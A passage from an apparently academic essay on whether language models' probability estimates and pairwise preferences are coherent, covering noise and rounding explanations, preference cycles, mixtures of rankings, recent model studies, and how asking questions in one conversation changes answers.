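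The upside-down U is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale helps to produce it. Answers between 0 and 1 with an average of μ can't have a variance above μ(1 − μ), so they have less room to vary when the average is near 0 or 1. The pattern in the expressions also doesn't prove that noise or sampling caused it. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 0.5 to every question would show the same pattern. In the table, that person would score 0 in the first two rows, 50 in the next two and 100 in the last. A model that had learned to hedge in training could therefore deviate in the same way as people do, even with no random error.

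### What newer models show

Most of the evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 comes from studies with other aims. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 about elections, the total of its probabilities for four joint outcomes missed 1 by only 0.001 on average. Under Costello and Watts's model, noise at rate d would make that total 1 + 2d, so d would be about 0.0005. Noise that small doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 so often rated a joint outcome as more likely than one of its parts. But the total may have stayed close to 1 because GPT-5 could see some of its earlier answers.

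For Potash's seven models, the total probability given to the possible states of a hidden cause had a median deviation from 1 of at most about 0.02. This is weak evidence about totals over three states, which made up only 25 of the 130 totals per model. The rest involved two states, where symmetric noise would leave the average total at 1 anyway. Even if all 25 three-state totals came to 1.1, the median would hardly move. Calculating the three-state totals separately would be a direct test.

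In Potash's test, a common pull towards 0.5 would produce residuals in both directions, so the lack of a shared direction in his persistent residuals doesn't rule one out. Suppose a news source has a 0.9 chance of being careful, and an event has a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't, which makes the event's true probability 0.82. If d = 0.1 affects every answer, including the conditional ones, the direct answer is 0.756, while the other answers imply 0.705. The residual is +0.05. If the two conditional probabilities are swapped, the residual is −0.05.

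### Complements that don't add up

Symmetric noise can't explain an average mismatch between a question and its negation, such as the large shortfall in Qwen's first-token probabilities in Li and colleagues' test.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models, in separate conversations, whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and whether it would not.

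| Model | Will | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 88% | 123% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 20% | 90% | 110% |

These are single answers, chosen to illustrate incoherence, so noise could account for any of them.

Random error can produce a mismatch even in the averages if it isn't symmetric. Suppose the person reads a "no" as "yes" with probability a, and a "yes" as "no" with probability b. The average estimate is then a + (1 − a − b)P, so the average estimates for an event and its negation add up to 1 + a − b. To produce Qwen's first-token shortfall of 0.264, b would have to exceed a by 0.264, which is a strong leaning towards "no".

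A researcher who can choose both error rates, *a* and *b*, can explain almost any complement sum, so random error needs a further test as an explanation. One test is to split an event into two parts. If the explanation is right, the model's average answers for the parts should together exceed its average answer for the whole by *a*. Suppose this excess is 0.15, and the average answers to a question and its negation add up to 1.12. Then *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.03, and the average answers for three events of which exactly one must happen should add up to 1 + 2*a* − *b*, or 1.27. A total near 1 would count against the explanation.

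Nested events are useful too. Gemini gave an 80 percent chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90 percent chance that it would close below $140, although any close below $140 is also below $150. Noise can reverse the order of two single answers like this, but not the order of the average answers to the two questions, because the average estimate rises with the true probability as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

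All these tests assume that error rates are the same for every question, which Costello and Watts call somewhat unrealistic. A model might make more errors on "A and not B" than on A, so a pattern that holds across many events and several expressions is much better evidence of noise than a single sum.

### Rounding, clipping and log-odds

Rounding can create a one-sided mismatch without any noise. A model that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three events but answers in tenths gives 0.3 each time, for a total of 0.9 instead of 1. Some noise in the estimates can reduce this mismatch, because the model then sometimes answers 0.4. In Costello and Watts's simulations with noisy estimates, even rounding to tenths barely changed the distribution of the first expression in their table.

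But rounding can also make averaging look harmful. In 2009, Nilsson and colleagues asked people for the same estimates twice and found more conjunction fallacies in the averages than in the single answers. Costello and Watts reproduced this with a simulated reasoner that rounded to tenths. It committed the fallacy in 16 percent of single answers and 19 percent of averages. Rounding often gives "A and B" exactly the same probability as A, which doesn't count as a fallacy, and averaging two rounded answers breaks many of these ties. A researcher who counts only violations could conclude that the reasoner had become less coherent.

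Random error can shift average answers away from 0 and 1, because answers can't go past those limits. Suppose a model's underlying estimates for three events are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and it adds normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If it replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, its average answers add up to about 1.02, although the underlying estimates add up to 1.

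Log-odds have no such limits, but they are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Potash moved any answer below 0.01 or above 0.99 to the nearer bound. Between 7 and 10 percent of each model's answers were at or beyond these bounds. When he widened the bounds to 0.001 and 0.999, Gemini 3.8 Flash's mean residual rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while no other model's changed by more than 0.02. Gemini had given the most answers of exactly 0 or 1. Its score therefore depended partly on how Potash treated a small number of extreme answers.

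Averaging in log-odds can also change a total. Suppose a model gives each of two events a probability of 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and always gives a third event 0.4. The average probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add to 1. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.25 instead of each 0.3, so the total becomes 0.9. With just an event and its negation, the distortions cancel, as they do for symmetric noise.

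### Is a steady bias incoherence by another name?

Someone who has to act on a model's answers may not care why they are biased. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the model's probabilities for them add up to 1.1. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it with $1 bets and win 10 cents every time, and averaging the model's answers first doesn't prevent this. For a bettor or a company that publishes forecasts, these answers are incoherent, even if the memory behind them is consistent.

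The cause matters to anyone who wants to correct the answers. If the bias has the form (1 − 2d)P + d, subtracting d and dividing by 1 − 2d removes it. With d = 0.1, average answers of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.34 become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which add up to 1. A researcher can estimate d on one set of questions and check whether the correction also works on others. If it does, the answers probably come from consistent estimates. If the underlying estimates added up to 1.1, there would be no consistent set to recover.

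This defence works better for the noisy reader than for the Bayesian Sampler. Before it draws any samples, the Bayesian Sampler gives every event a probability of 0.5. If exactly one of three events must happen, its starting probabilities add up to 1.5, which is incoherent even without random error. An agent that knew there were three outcomes could add one imaginary case for each and divide by eleven instead of ten, and its answers would always add up to 1. Starting at 0.5 is reasonable for an agent that sees only one yes-or-no question and doesn't know how many alternatives there are. A language model questioned in separate conversations may well be in that position.

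## When does a cycle in repeated choices show incoherent preferences?

We learn less from a choice than from a probability. If a model picks contract A over contract B, we know which one it favored but not by how much, so a single pair leaves no residual to measure. With three options, the choices may form a cycle, like the preferences of the job candidate in the money pump, but an agent with an ordinary ranking can produce the same three choices by making one mistake.

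### Cycles that come from mistakes

Suppose an agent ranks A over B over C and picks the wrong option in 10 percent of its choices, independently each time. In each round, a researcher asks it about each of the three pairs once. The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A if it makes two correct choices and then one mistake, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes and one correct choice, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. In total, 9 percent of rounds contain a cycle.

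However, the probability that the same cycle appears in two independent rounds is only 0.081² + 0.009², or about 0.7 percent. An agent whose preferences really are cyclic would repeat its cycle much more often.

| Agent | Cycle in one round | Same cycle in two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks A over B over C, errs 10% of the time | 9% | 0.7% |
| Has no preference and picks at random | 25% | 3.1% |
| Prefers in a cycle, errs 10% of the time | 73% | 53% |

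Asking about each pair more times makes cycles rarer for the first agent but not for the random one. If the researcher asks about each pair 11 times and takes the majority answer, the first agent's errors produce a cycle only about 3 times in 10,000. The random agent's majorities still form a cycle a quarter of the time, however often the researcher asks, because each majority is equally likely to go either way. A cycle of narrow majorities may therefore mean only that the agent is nearly indifferent.

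### Estimating errors from reversals

In practice, nobody knows an agent's error rate beforehand. True-and-error models, which psychologists developed for human choices, estimate it by asking the same question twice. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, let every choice have its own error rate and every person have any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. They estimated the error rates from how often people reversed their answers to repeated questions. If the true preference stays the same and each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong. The reversal rate is therefore:

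r = 2e(1 − e)

A reversal rate of 18 percent implies an error rate of 10 percent.

*Individual true and error model* describes a test of transitivity in which researchers ask about each of the three pairs twice in every block of trials. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block but may change between blocks. Researchers estimate how often each of the eight possible patterns of true preference occurs, of which six are rankings and two are cycles.

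For example, suppose the error rate is 10 percent and the same cycle appears twice in 5 percent of blocks. Errors would produce a repeated cycle in 0.7 percent of the blocks where the person's true preferences follow any of the six rankings, compared with 53 percent of the blocks where those preferences are cyclic. To produce the observed 5 percent, the person must have cyclic preferences in about 8 percent of blocks.

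The data can also show that the statistical model is wrong, because the model has only ten free numbers to fit the frequencies of 64 possible outcomes (two answers to each of three questions). Those ten are the three error rates and the shares of seven patterns. The eighth share is fixed because all eight must add up to 1.

### Tversky's gambles and Condorcet's voters

Much of this work responds to a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who reported that some people chose in cycles between specially constructed gambles. An invented trio shows how this could happen:

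| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $5.00 |
| B | 34% | $4.75 |
| C | 38% | $4.50 |

Someone might compare the chances of winning first and look at the prizes only when the chances differ by less than 5 percentage points. She would choose A over B and B over C for the larger prize, but C over A because its chance of winning is 8 percentage points higher. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

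Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote Tversky's view that preference should be defined using probabilities, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Tversky tested a rule called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then they should choose A over C at least half the time.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter's team argues that people can break this rule without ever having intransitive preferences. An example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows why. He was concerned with voters, but the same arithmetic applies to one person whose ranking changes. Suppose she uses each of three rankings a third of the time:

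| Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although each of her rankings is transitive.

There is still a limit to what such a mixture of orderings can produce. Each of the six possible rankings gives one or two "yes" answers to the three questions in the table, and only a cycle gives three or none. The average over any mixture of rankings must therefore lie between 1 and 2:

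1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Psychologists call this rule the triangle inequality. Condorcet's case lies exactly on the upper limit. An agent with a true cycle and an error rate of 10 percent would break the rule, with a total of 2.7, or 0.3 if its cycle ran the other way.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Many of the data sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. *Risky decision making* also states that such a mixture could have produced Tversky's data, and that later attempts to repeat his study didn't find the pattern he reported.

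### What choice frequencies leave out

Michael Birnbaum, who developed many of the true-and-error studies, objected that choice frequencies can hide real cycles. For example, three invented agents each choose either option in every pair half the time, so all three satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

| Agent | Rounds that contain a cycle |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the six rankings at random for each round | 0% |
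| Tosses a coin for every choice | 25% |
| Picks one of the two cycles at random for each round | 100% |

We can distinguish these agents only by the combination of answers within a round. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, reports that defenders of the frequency method conceded that it misdiagnoses some of his hypothetical examples but still defended its use.

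The two sides also disagreed about whether a person's choices are independent of each other. Suppose someone who chooses each option half the time reverses her answers to all 20 questions between one block and the next. The probability of this would be about one in a million if her choices were independent, but we would expect it if her ranking had reversed between the blocks.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, found that most of their participants violated both independence and stationarity, which requires choice probabilities to stay the same over time. Very few showed systematic cycles. The experiments used several sets of gambles with values in common, so that a person who followed a lexicographic semiorder in one set should show predictable cycles in another. Only one of the 136 participants had cycles in two sets that a single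 lexicographic semiorder could explain, and that person violated another of its predictions.

People do occasionally seem to have real cycles. *Dominance and transitivity* describes a later experiment in which 22 people answered each question 60 times. Most satisfied transitivity, but six showed some evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and one more person's choices fitted a rule of choosing whichever gamble is more likely to beat the other. That rule can produce cycles even when the agent applies it perfectly. For example, three dice could have faces showing 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

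The true-and-error method can't be applied directly to language models questioned in separate conversations. A person may keep the same ranking through a block of questions, but a model that chooses its ranking at random can switch between conversations. Suppose a model draws one of Condorcet's three rankings at random in each conversation. Over three conversations, one for each pair, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A with a probability of (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, even though it follows a transitive ranking in each conversation.

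A model with one fixed cycle and an error rate of one-third would produce the same answers with exactly the same frequencies. More separate calls can't distinguish these two models, because they only measure the choice frequencies more precisely. That may rule out some explanations, but it can't show that a mixture of orderings is the right one.

### One score for every option

A common way to summarize a model's choices is an independent-noise utility model, which gives each option a fixed score θ and adds a new random error ε at every choice. The agent picks option i over option j if:

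θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ

In the Bradley–Terry version, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75 percent of the time, its odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika's team fitted a similar model, which gives each option one noisy score, and reported that more capable language models seemed to have more coherent values. A good fit shows that a single scale accounts for many of a language model's choices, but not that the remaining errors are random.

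Cycles seem to be rare in at least one simple task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes twelve models choosing between portfolios with different expected returns and risks. After correction for position bias, a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C in 86 to 100 percent of cases. Choosing between A and C at random would have given 50 percent. But adding a clearly worse third portfolio often changed the odds between the original two, which shouldn't happen if each portfolio has a fixed score and the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

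If every option's error has the same distribution, independent-noise models predict strong stochastic transitivity, which is stricter than weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. This follows because a larger difference in scores makes the choice more consistent, and the scores of A and C are at least as far apart as those of A and B or B and C.

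Four sets of frequencies show how the rules differ:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The second row comes from *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026), which discusses an experiment on snacks. A is KitKat, B is M&M's and C is Fruit Snacks. A population in which nobody has incoherent preferences or makes mistakes would produce these frequencies if 58 percent ranked the snacks ABC, 23 percent CAB, 16 percent CBA and 3 percent ACB.

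No mixture of rankings can produce the third row if the agent makes no errors. If A beats B in 90 percent of choices and B beats C in 90 percent, both must hold in at least 80 percent of the rankings the agent draws, so A should beat C at least that often. But a single ranking can explain this row if the agent finds A and C hard to compare and picks the wrong one 40 percent of the time. Si's example is health insurance plans that differ in price, doctors and covered services.

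A failure of any one rule can therefore be explained without incoherent preferences. Frequencies that fail both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, such as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, are much harder to explain this way. If each pair has an error rate below 50 percent, errors only pull its frequency towards one-half, so the frequencies without errors would violate the triangle inequality by even more. Neither a single ranking nor a mixture of rankings could explain this pattern, even with such errors. This assumes that the options mean the same thing in every comparison and that their positions and labels have no effect.

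### Do several orderings predict models better than one?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the single-score explanation on seven models whose weights anyone can download. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items, two at a time. They chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a driverless car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with several samples of each combination.

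The team ranked the items in each task by how often they won. For every three items in ranked order, it measured how far the first item's win rate against the third fell below the larger of the other two win rates. If the first beats the second with frequency 0.90, the second beats the third with frequency 0.90, and the first beats the third with frequency 0.60, the shortfall is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. To estimate the average shortfall that sampling noise alone would produce, the team then simulated 1,000 data sets with the same number of comparisons as the real data, in which win rates could only rise with the gap in the ranking.

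The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained statistically significant when Chawla's team analysed each combination of wording and order separately. It ranged from about 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 on the driverless-car dilemmas. An excess of 0.0002 is too small to matter in practice, even if it isn't due to chance.

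These results are strong evidence against a single score with equally noisy errors, but they don't rule out other single-score models. Suppose a language model's judgments of isotopes A and B are fairly consistent, but its judgments of C vary widely. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the errors have standard deviations of 0.3 for A and B but 5 for C, A beats B 99 percent of the time but beats C only 66 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though every isotope has a fixed score.

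Labels could also have contributed. According to the team's algorithm, its software drew two random letters to label each pair of items and kept them for every wording and order. A model that favored some letters would therefore have been biased differently on different pairs. Drawing new letters for every call would remove this bias, but separating the wordings and orders wouldn't.

Chawla's team then fitted a mixture of orderings, each with its own scores and noise:

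P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ]

Here πₖ is the share of choices that follow ordering k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the probability that the model ignores the scores and chooses at random, with equal odds for each item. To compare this mixture with a single ordering, the team hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted both to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. The mixture predicted as well as the single ordering or better in most cases. It helped most with half-lives and driverless-car dilemmas, and made little or no difference for jokes and cities.

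This is better evidence for some shared structure than the shortfalls alone, because a bias towards randomly assigned letters shouldn't help to predict pairs that the mixture wasn't fitted to. But structures other than a mixture could also improve those predictions, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated between items.

The number of orderings is the exponential of the entropy, the same calculation that Graham's team used for effective positions. It was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, so one ordering had practically all the weight in each. All eight still had significant shortfalls. One of them, OLMo 3 on half-lives, had an excess of 0.077, among the largest in the study. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity is therefore not by itself a sign of several orderings.

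The highest counts should also be read with caution. DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.89 effective orderings on the driverless-car dilemmas, close to the maximum of five that the analysis allowed. In the team's simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but five less reliably.

Extra orderings don't necessarily represent different values either. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla's team calls this structured confusion, because only one ranking is correct. The team interprets the orderings on the driverless-car dilemmas as competing values. Whether a model with several orderings counts as one agent is a separate question.

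### Ranking moral violations

A second study found much less support for mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. One pair contrasted a woman who throws her cat across the room with a girl who takes the car against her father's orders. The team presented six groups of situations, from more to less severe, in two orders each, which gave 12 sets of 21 pairs for every model.

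The models had to answer "1" or "2" without reasoning first, and the team read the probability of each number directly from the first token, so the figures contain no sampling noise. The team then ran three tests on every set. Two tested for a single ranking by checking whether the model favored the higher-ranked violation in every pair with a probability of at least 50 percent, or at least 90 percent. In the third, the mixture test, the team checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles could produce all 21 probabilities exactly. This required checking the rankings directly, because the triangle inequality is necessary but not sufficient for such a mixture when there are more than five options.

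| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings | Mixture after pooling all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Passes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Passes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Passes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Passes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Fails |
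| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

Passing the 50 percent test in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. If each majority went either way at random, only 0.24 percent of sets would fit a ranking. But the ranking needn't reflect moral judgment. A model that always chose the first situation could pass in every set if the principles always appeared in the same order, because its choices would follow that order.

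The model's ranking or its pattern of cycles changed in 26 of 30 comparisons between the original and reversed orders, which suggests that position had a large effect. In one group, reversing the pairs moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

### How pooling can create an ordering

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on the pooled data, although it had failed on all 12 sets individually. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matched only the rankings from the two sets in one severity group.

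Averaging across sets can cancel out cycles that run in opposite directions. If a model's choices always follow one cycle in one set and the reverse cycle in another, then on average it chooses each option in every pair 50 percent of the time. An equal mixture of all possible rankings would give the same average, so the pooled data pass the mixture test.

Pooling can never make data that fit mixtures fail the test. If each of 12 sets fits a mixture, then combining those mixtures in equal parts fits the average. Pooling can, however, destroy a single ranking. Wasson's team gives this example:

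| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, ranking A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Set 2, ranking B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The average majorities form a cycle even though neither set does.

Pooling the two presentation orders is justified as a standard correction for position bias, provided that the bias cancels. Pooling the six severity groups combines different situations, and a model may reasonably give loyalty more weight in one than in another. Wasson's pooled test does both. Testing the average of the two orders within each severity group would show how many failures remain after correcting for position.

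### Do the two studies conflict?

Chawla's team says that no random utility model with independent, identically distributed errors can explain its data, while Wasson's team finds that most of its sets fit a single ranking and few fit a "general random utility model". The two findings seem to conflict partly because the teams use "random utility" differently. Chawla's team uses it to mean one fixed score per option plus independent errors, which implies strong stochastic transitivity. Wasson's team lets the scores vary together in any way, so its model covers every possible mixture of rankings. Condorcet's three rankings fit Wasson's definition but not Chawla's.

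Wasson's and Chawla's teams also define a single ranking differently. Under Wasson's 50 percent test, each pair can have its own error rate as long as the higher-ranked option is chosen at least half the time. A model with choice frequencies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 passes this test but fails Chawla's.

A disagreement about mixtures remains. Each of Chawla's orderings adds random errors to fixed scores, so every draw ranks the options transitively. Tossing a coin for a pair gives the same frequencies as choosing a ranking at random. Any frequencies Chawla's mixture can produce would therefore pass Wasson's mixture test, so the 47 sets that failed can't have come exactly from such a mixture.

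However, Chawla's team showed that mixtures often predict better than a single ordering, not that they fit exactly. Wasson's mixture test is also very strict, because the probabilities contain no sampling noise and the mixture has no separate allowance for error. If a model chooses A over B and B over C each 99 percent of the time, the test requires it to choose A over C at least 98 percent of the time. A model that does so only 95 percent of the time fails, even though the ranking A, B, C describes its choices almost perfectly. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90 percent test failed the mixture test, but a count of failures doesn't show how far each set missed.

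The data also differ, because Chawla's team fitted its mixtures to counts pooled over four wordings and both orders. By Wasson's argument, pooling could make a mixture fit better than it would in any one condition. Some of the orderings in a mixture might reflect different responses to different wordings.

Several of Chawla's models also reasoned before answering, and their reasoning might have settled on different considerations in different samples. Wasson's models had to answer immediately, so no earlier random step could select an ordering. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Chawla's team also found several orderings in Qwen 2.5 14B, which doesn't reason first. The studies had no models in common, and only one of Chawla's four tasks was about morality.

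A better comparison would give the same models the same items and collect both first-token probabilities and repeated answers after reasoning. It would analyse each wording and order separately, and draw new labels for every call. For each set, researchers could measure the distance to the nearest mixture and to the nearest single ranking, after subtracting what sampling noise would produce. If the choices were close to a mixture only after pooling, that would suggest an artefact. If they were close in each condition, and the mixture also predicted new pairs better than a single ranking with unequal errors, the case for several orderings would be much stronger.

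Researchers can test whether a mixture of rankings fits the choices even with 50 items, which have far too many rankings to check one by one. The triangle inequalities are enough to decide this for five or fewer items, so researchers could test many small groups.

Choice frequencies alone can't identify the mixture, so evidence from outside the choices would help most. Chawla's team suggests examining the models' written reasoning or their internal activations. For example, researchers could sort the samples from the driverless-car dilemmas by whether the model gave protecting vulnerable people or protecting high-status people as its reason. If a mixture of values explains the cycles, the choices within each group should follow a consistent ranking, and the two rankings should differ. If the same cycle appeared within both groups, a mixture of these two values wouldn't explain it.

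## What does asking both questions in one conversation add?

A model that draws a new ranking in every conversation can appear to choose in cycles, although it never contradicts itself within a conversation. The same problem arises with probabilities. In the opening case, the two answers came from different conversations, so we don't know what the model would have said about the negation right after answering 0.62 for X. A researcher can find out by asking both questions in one conversation, but the model can then adjust its second answer to fit the first.

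### Three ways to ask

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, describe software that gives questionnaires to language models in three formats:

| Format | How the researcher asks | What the model can see when it answers the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | Each question in its own conversation | Only the second question |
| Sequential | One question per turn in the same conversation | Both questions and its first answer |
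| Battery | All questions in one prompt, with one reply | Both questions and whatever it has written so far |

The sequential and battery formats are both shared conversations, but they differ in what the model has seen when it gives its first answer. In the sequential format, the model answers the first question without knowing that another will follow, exactly as it would in a separate conversation. In the battery format, it reads both questions before answering either, so if it reasons first, it can choose both numbers together.

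Asking questions together can change the answers even when no logical rule connects the questions. Kreutner's team had ten models play 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. The team compared a battery format, which puts all the questions in one prompt, with a single-item format, which asks each question separately. For Llama-3.3-70B, the battery format brought the spread of ratings within each part of the population about 8 percent closer to the real spread than the single-item format did, but it hardly changed the average error for individual respondents. The smaller Gemma-3-4B did best with the single-item format.

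The formats also differ in total input length. One respondent's 16 questions took 723 tokens in the battery format, 4,288 in the single-item format and 8,216 in the sequential format, where the transcript grows with every turn.

### Which answers belong together?

Suppose a model answers 0.3 half the time and 0.7 half the time when asked about X, and does the same when asked about its negation. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to 1. Two very different models could produce these answers:

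| | X | Not X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, half of conversations | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Model A, other half | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Model B, half of conversations | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model B, other half | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Model A is coherent in every conversation, and Model B in none. Separate conversations can't distinguish them, however often the researcher repeats the questions, because they never show which answer to one question goes with which answer to the other. The variance of the total shows what is missing:

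Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b)

The answer for X is a, the answer for its negation is b, and each has a variance of 0.04. Answers from separate conversations are independent, so their covariance is zero and the total, a + b, has a variance of 0.08 for both models. In a shared conversation, the covariance is −0.04 for Model A, which makes the variance of the total zero, and +0.04 for Model B, which makes it 0.16.

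A model might behave like Model A because it interprets "launch", or fills in a missing deadline, differently in different conversations. It is more likely to use the same interpretation for both questions when they appear in one conversation, so asking them together can remove a residual caused by mismatched interpretations.

### Agreement by subtraction

However, a model that has just given 0.7 for X can subtract that from 1 to get 0.3 for the negation, as GPT-5 may have done with the election questions. The 0.7 could have been a wild guess, so a total of 1 doesn't show that the model had a stable estimate for X beforehand.

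Asking in both orders can reveal the difference. Let a be the model's answer for X when that question comes first, and b its answer for the negation when that comes first. A model that always subtracts gives X a probability of a in one order and 1 − b in the other. The gap between them is:

a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

This is the residual from separate conversations. With the numbers from the opening case:

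| Order | X | Not X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Not X first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Each conversation is coherent on its own, but the probability of X differs by the original 0.12 depending on which question came first. A researcher who used only one order would miss this difference.

### The same choice in experiments on people

Psychologists face a similar choice between two designs. In a between-subjects test, each person answers only one of the questions, and the researcher compares the groups' averages. In a within-subjects test, each person answers all of them.

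In *How to Show That 9 > 221*, Birnbaum (1999) demonstrated a danger of the between-subjects design. He asked some people to rate how large 9 is and others to rate 221, and 9 got the higher average rating. His explanation is that each number brings its own comparison to mind, so 9 seems large among single digits and 221 seems small among three-digit numbers. Nobody had contradicted themselves, and anyone who saw both numbers would have known which was larger.

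A within-subjects test avoids this problem, but people can notice how the questions are related and adjust their answers. Separate conversations with a model are like a within-subjects test in that the same weights answer both questions, but like a between-subjects test in that each question can suggest its own context and the model can't compare its answers.

Even people whose answers fit together may have started from an arbitrary number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, had students turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price and say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the prices still made sense relative to each other,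 since nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

The researchers found the influence of the digits by comparing students who had started from different numbers. They wouldn't have seen it in one student's prices alone. A model that gets its second answer by subtracting the first is coherent in the same way, because the two answers fit together however it arrived at the first.

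Andrews and Sarkar ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-120B in separate sessions, adding remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompts. This remark made the model's probabilities significantly less coherent. Suppose the 70% pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. Answers of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.25 and 0.79, which sum to 1.04. In a shared conversation, a model that subtracted its first answer from 1 would answer 0.25 and 0.75, and you couldn't see the remark's influence in the total.

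### Direct comparisons on probabilities

In three studies, researchers asked models for the probabilities of an event and its negation, separately and together. Asking for them together made the answers more coherent in all three, but the studies differ in how fully they explain why.

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of forecasting questions. Ten were pairs of an event and its negation, ten were pairs of paraphrases, and ten were series of six nested events, such as increasingly large falls in the stock market. In separate conversations, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the relevant sets. When the questions followed each other in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 percent of the sets and Gemma-4-31B in only one of the 30. Qwen-2.5-32B also improved a lot.

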